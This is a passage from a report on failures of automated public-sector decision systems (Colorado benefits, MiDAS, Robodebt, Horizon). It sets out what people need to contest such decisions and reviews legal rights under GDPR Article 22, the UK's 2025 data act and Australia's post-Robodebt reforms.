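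Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 but withdrew the amendment (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed abolishing the presumption and requiring court rules to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The government planned to change only the court rules, and peers objected that this would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Kidron asked how people could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence against them. Better disclosure rules could give them that access even if the presumption survives, provided that judges enforce the rules.

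### Whether easier changes would have helped

The four failures had different causes, and a better rule editor would have dealt with only some of them:

| System | Faulty rule or code | Faulty data | Unlawful policy | Unwilling institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | More than 900 rules misstated the law | Caseworkers entered false facts to get around them | No, the written law was mostly sound | Partly, since known errors waited up to two years |
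| MiDAS | Silence could count as fraud | Imported records were incomplete | Yes, findings without proper notice | Yes, until outside pressure grew |
| Robodebt | The formula worked as intended | Annual figures were accurate but unsuitable | Yes | Yes, for almost five years |
| Horizon | Software errors created shortfalls | Branch accounts were wrong as a result | Not the main cause | Yes, for about two decades |

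Colorado had the most to gain from rules that were easy to change. Its programmers could already change them and made hundreds of corrections, but they took too long and did not test enough. A caseworker who found the illegal limit for cancer patients needed a way to report it and someone obliged to act.

Easy revision would have made almost no difference to Robodebt. A programmer could have removed the averaging step quickly, but ministers and senior officials wanted the money it was expected to recover. No software feature can make the people in charge want to revise a formula. In the Post Office case, fixing an error in Horizon did not help a subpostmaster whom a court had already convicted.

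These cases are also a poor guide to automated decisions in general. Lawyers, journalists and inquiries investigated them because the systems failed badly, so they cannot show how often such systems fail or whether human officials would have made fewer mistakes. Systems that work correctly rarely get this scrutiny, but Citron points out that less dramatic errors are also more likely to stay hidden. A rule that underpays people by $5 a month, for example, may never lead to a lawsuit. The cases are better evidence of how mistakes persist, because they document who knew about the mistakes and what those people did.

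### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Each failure suggests something that would have let people find the mistake sooner:

1. **Public rules.** Citron wants agencies to publish the code they use, so that outsiders can compare it with the law. Some secrecy may be justified, for example in detecting fraud or screening air passengers.
2. **Dated versions and a record of each decision.** The record should list the facts, who entered them, and every rule the program applied. Colorado's system could not even produce a list of people whose benefits it had ended.
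3. **Notice that arrives.** A message in an abandoned online account is not notice, and silence should not count as a confession.
4. **Usable reasons.** One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months. Others learned only that they were ineligible, which gave them nothing to dispute.
5. **A reviewer who can change the result.** This person must have the time and authority to disagree with the program.
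6. **Reopened cases.** When a rule turns out to be wrong, the agency should find everyone it affected, including those who never complained.

A reviewer can still have automation bias. Citron recommends teaching hearing officers about it and requiring them to explain how much they relied on the computer. In studies she cites, such measures made people more critical of automated advice, but those studies did not involve benefit hearings.

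The cost of examining a system is a harder problem. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision, American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone partly by comparing the likely benefit with the expense. An expert might charge $50,000 to examine a benefits program for a claimant who has lost $2,000, but if the examination finds a rule that has wrongly denied the same amount to 3,000 people, it uncovers $6 million in errors. Citron therefore argues that courts should count the later cases too. Courts can't know in advance whether an examination will find anything, so a cheaper first step would be to check whether many similar claims have failed for the same reason.

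She also proposes that agencies test their programs on invented claimants before launch and after every policy change. Independent experts in benefits law would write these cases and decide the correct answers. A test case involving a pregnant woman with a low income, for example, would have revealed one of Colorado's illegal rules before it affected anyone. Contractors should perhaps not see the cases beforehand, since they could write code that passes the test but fails on other cases.

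Institutions seem to resist most when asked to reopen old decisions, because that means admitting mistakes and paying for them. The Post Office used a program called Capture in some branches before Horizon. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for its users, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office at first had no information about Capture, and that campaigners had pieced together how it worked. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction. The benefits department had also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and its review of those cases was still progressing slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

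### Legal rights in Europe and Britain

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorizes such decisions must include suitable safeguards. The article covers systems that follow hand-written rules as well as those that learn from data.

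The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights fairly broadly. In 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce such a result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it permits such decisions under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

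Britain loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The act allows organizations to automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organizations must still tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

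These rights would have suited the people affected by MiDAS well. In Colorado, caseworkers confirmed the results, so claimants would first have had to argue that the confirmation was not meaningful. The rights would have been nearly useless to the subpostmasters, because people at the Post Office decided to prosecute them and people in court decided to convict them. The rules of evidence and disclosure mattered much more in their cases.

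A successful challenge under Article 22 corrects only the decision about the person who brought it. Data protection law gives people a separate right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but neither right generally requires an organization to find others harmed by the same faulty rule.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language explanations of how programs work, and access for independent experts to the programs' rules. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, fully or in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports only that the government had promised to consider these two recommendations on automation.

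The first reforms changed the institutions that review decisions. Hamilton (2023) lists the recommendations that needed legislation, including the return of the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that looks for problems across government decision-making. Parliament restored the council in 2024 and replaced the tribunal that had heard the Robodebt appeals. The council could help with the weakness that Robodebt exposed, because its job includes noticing when a department keeps losing appeals for the same reason.

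The general framework has moved more slowly, and the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting the public about its contents in late 2024, more than a year after the commission reported. A narrower change to privacy law takes effect on December 10, 2026. Organizations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. People who receive a debt notice will be able to check whether a program may have been involved, but they will still have to rely on another law to get the debt reviewed.
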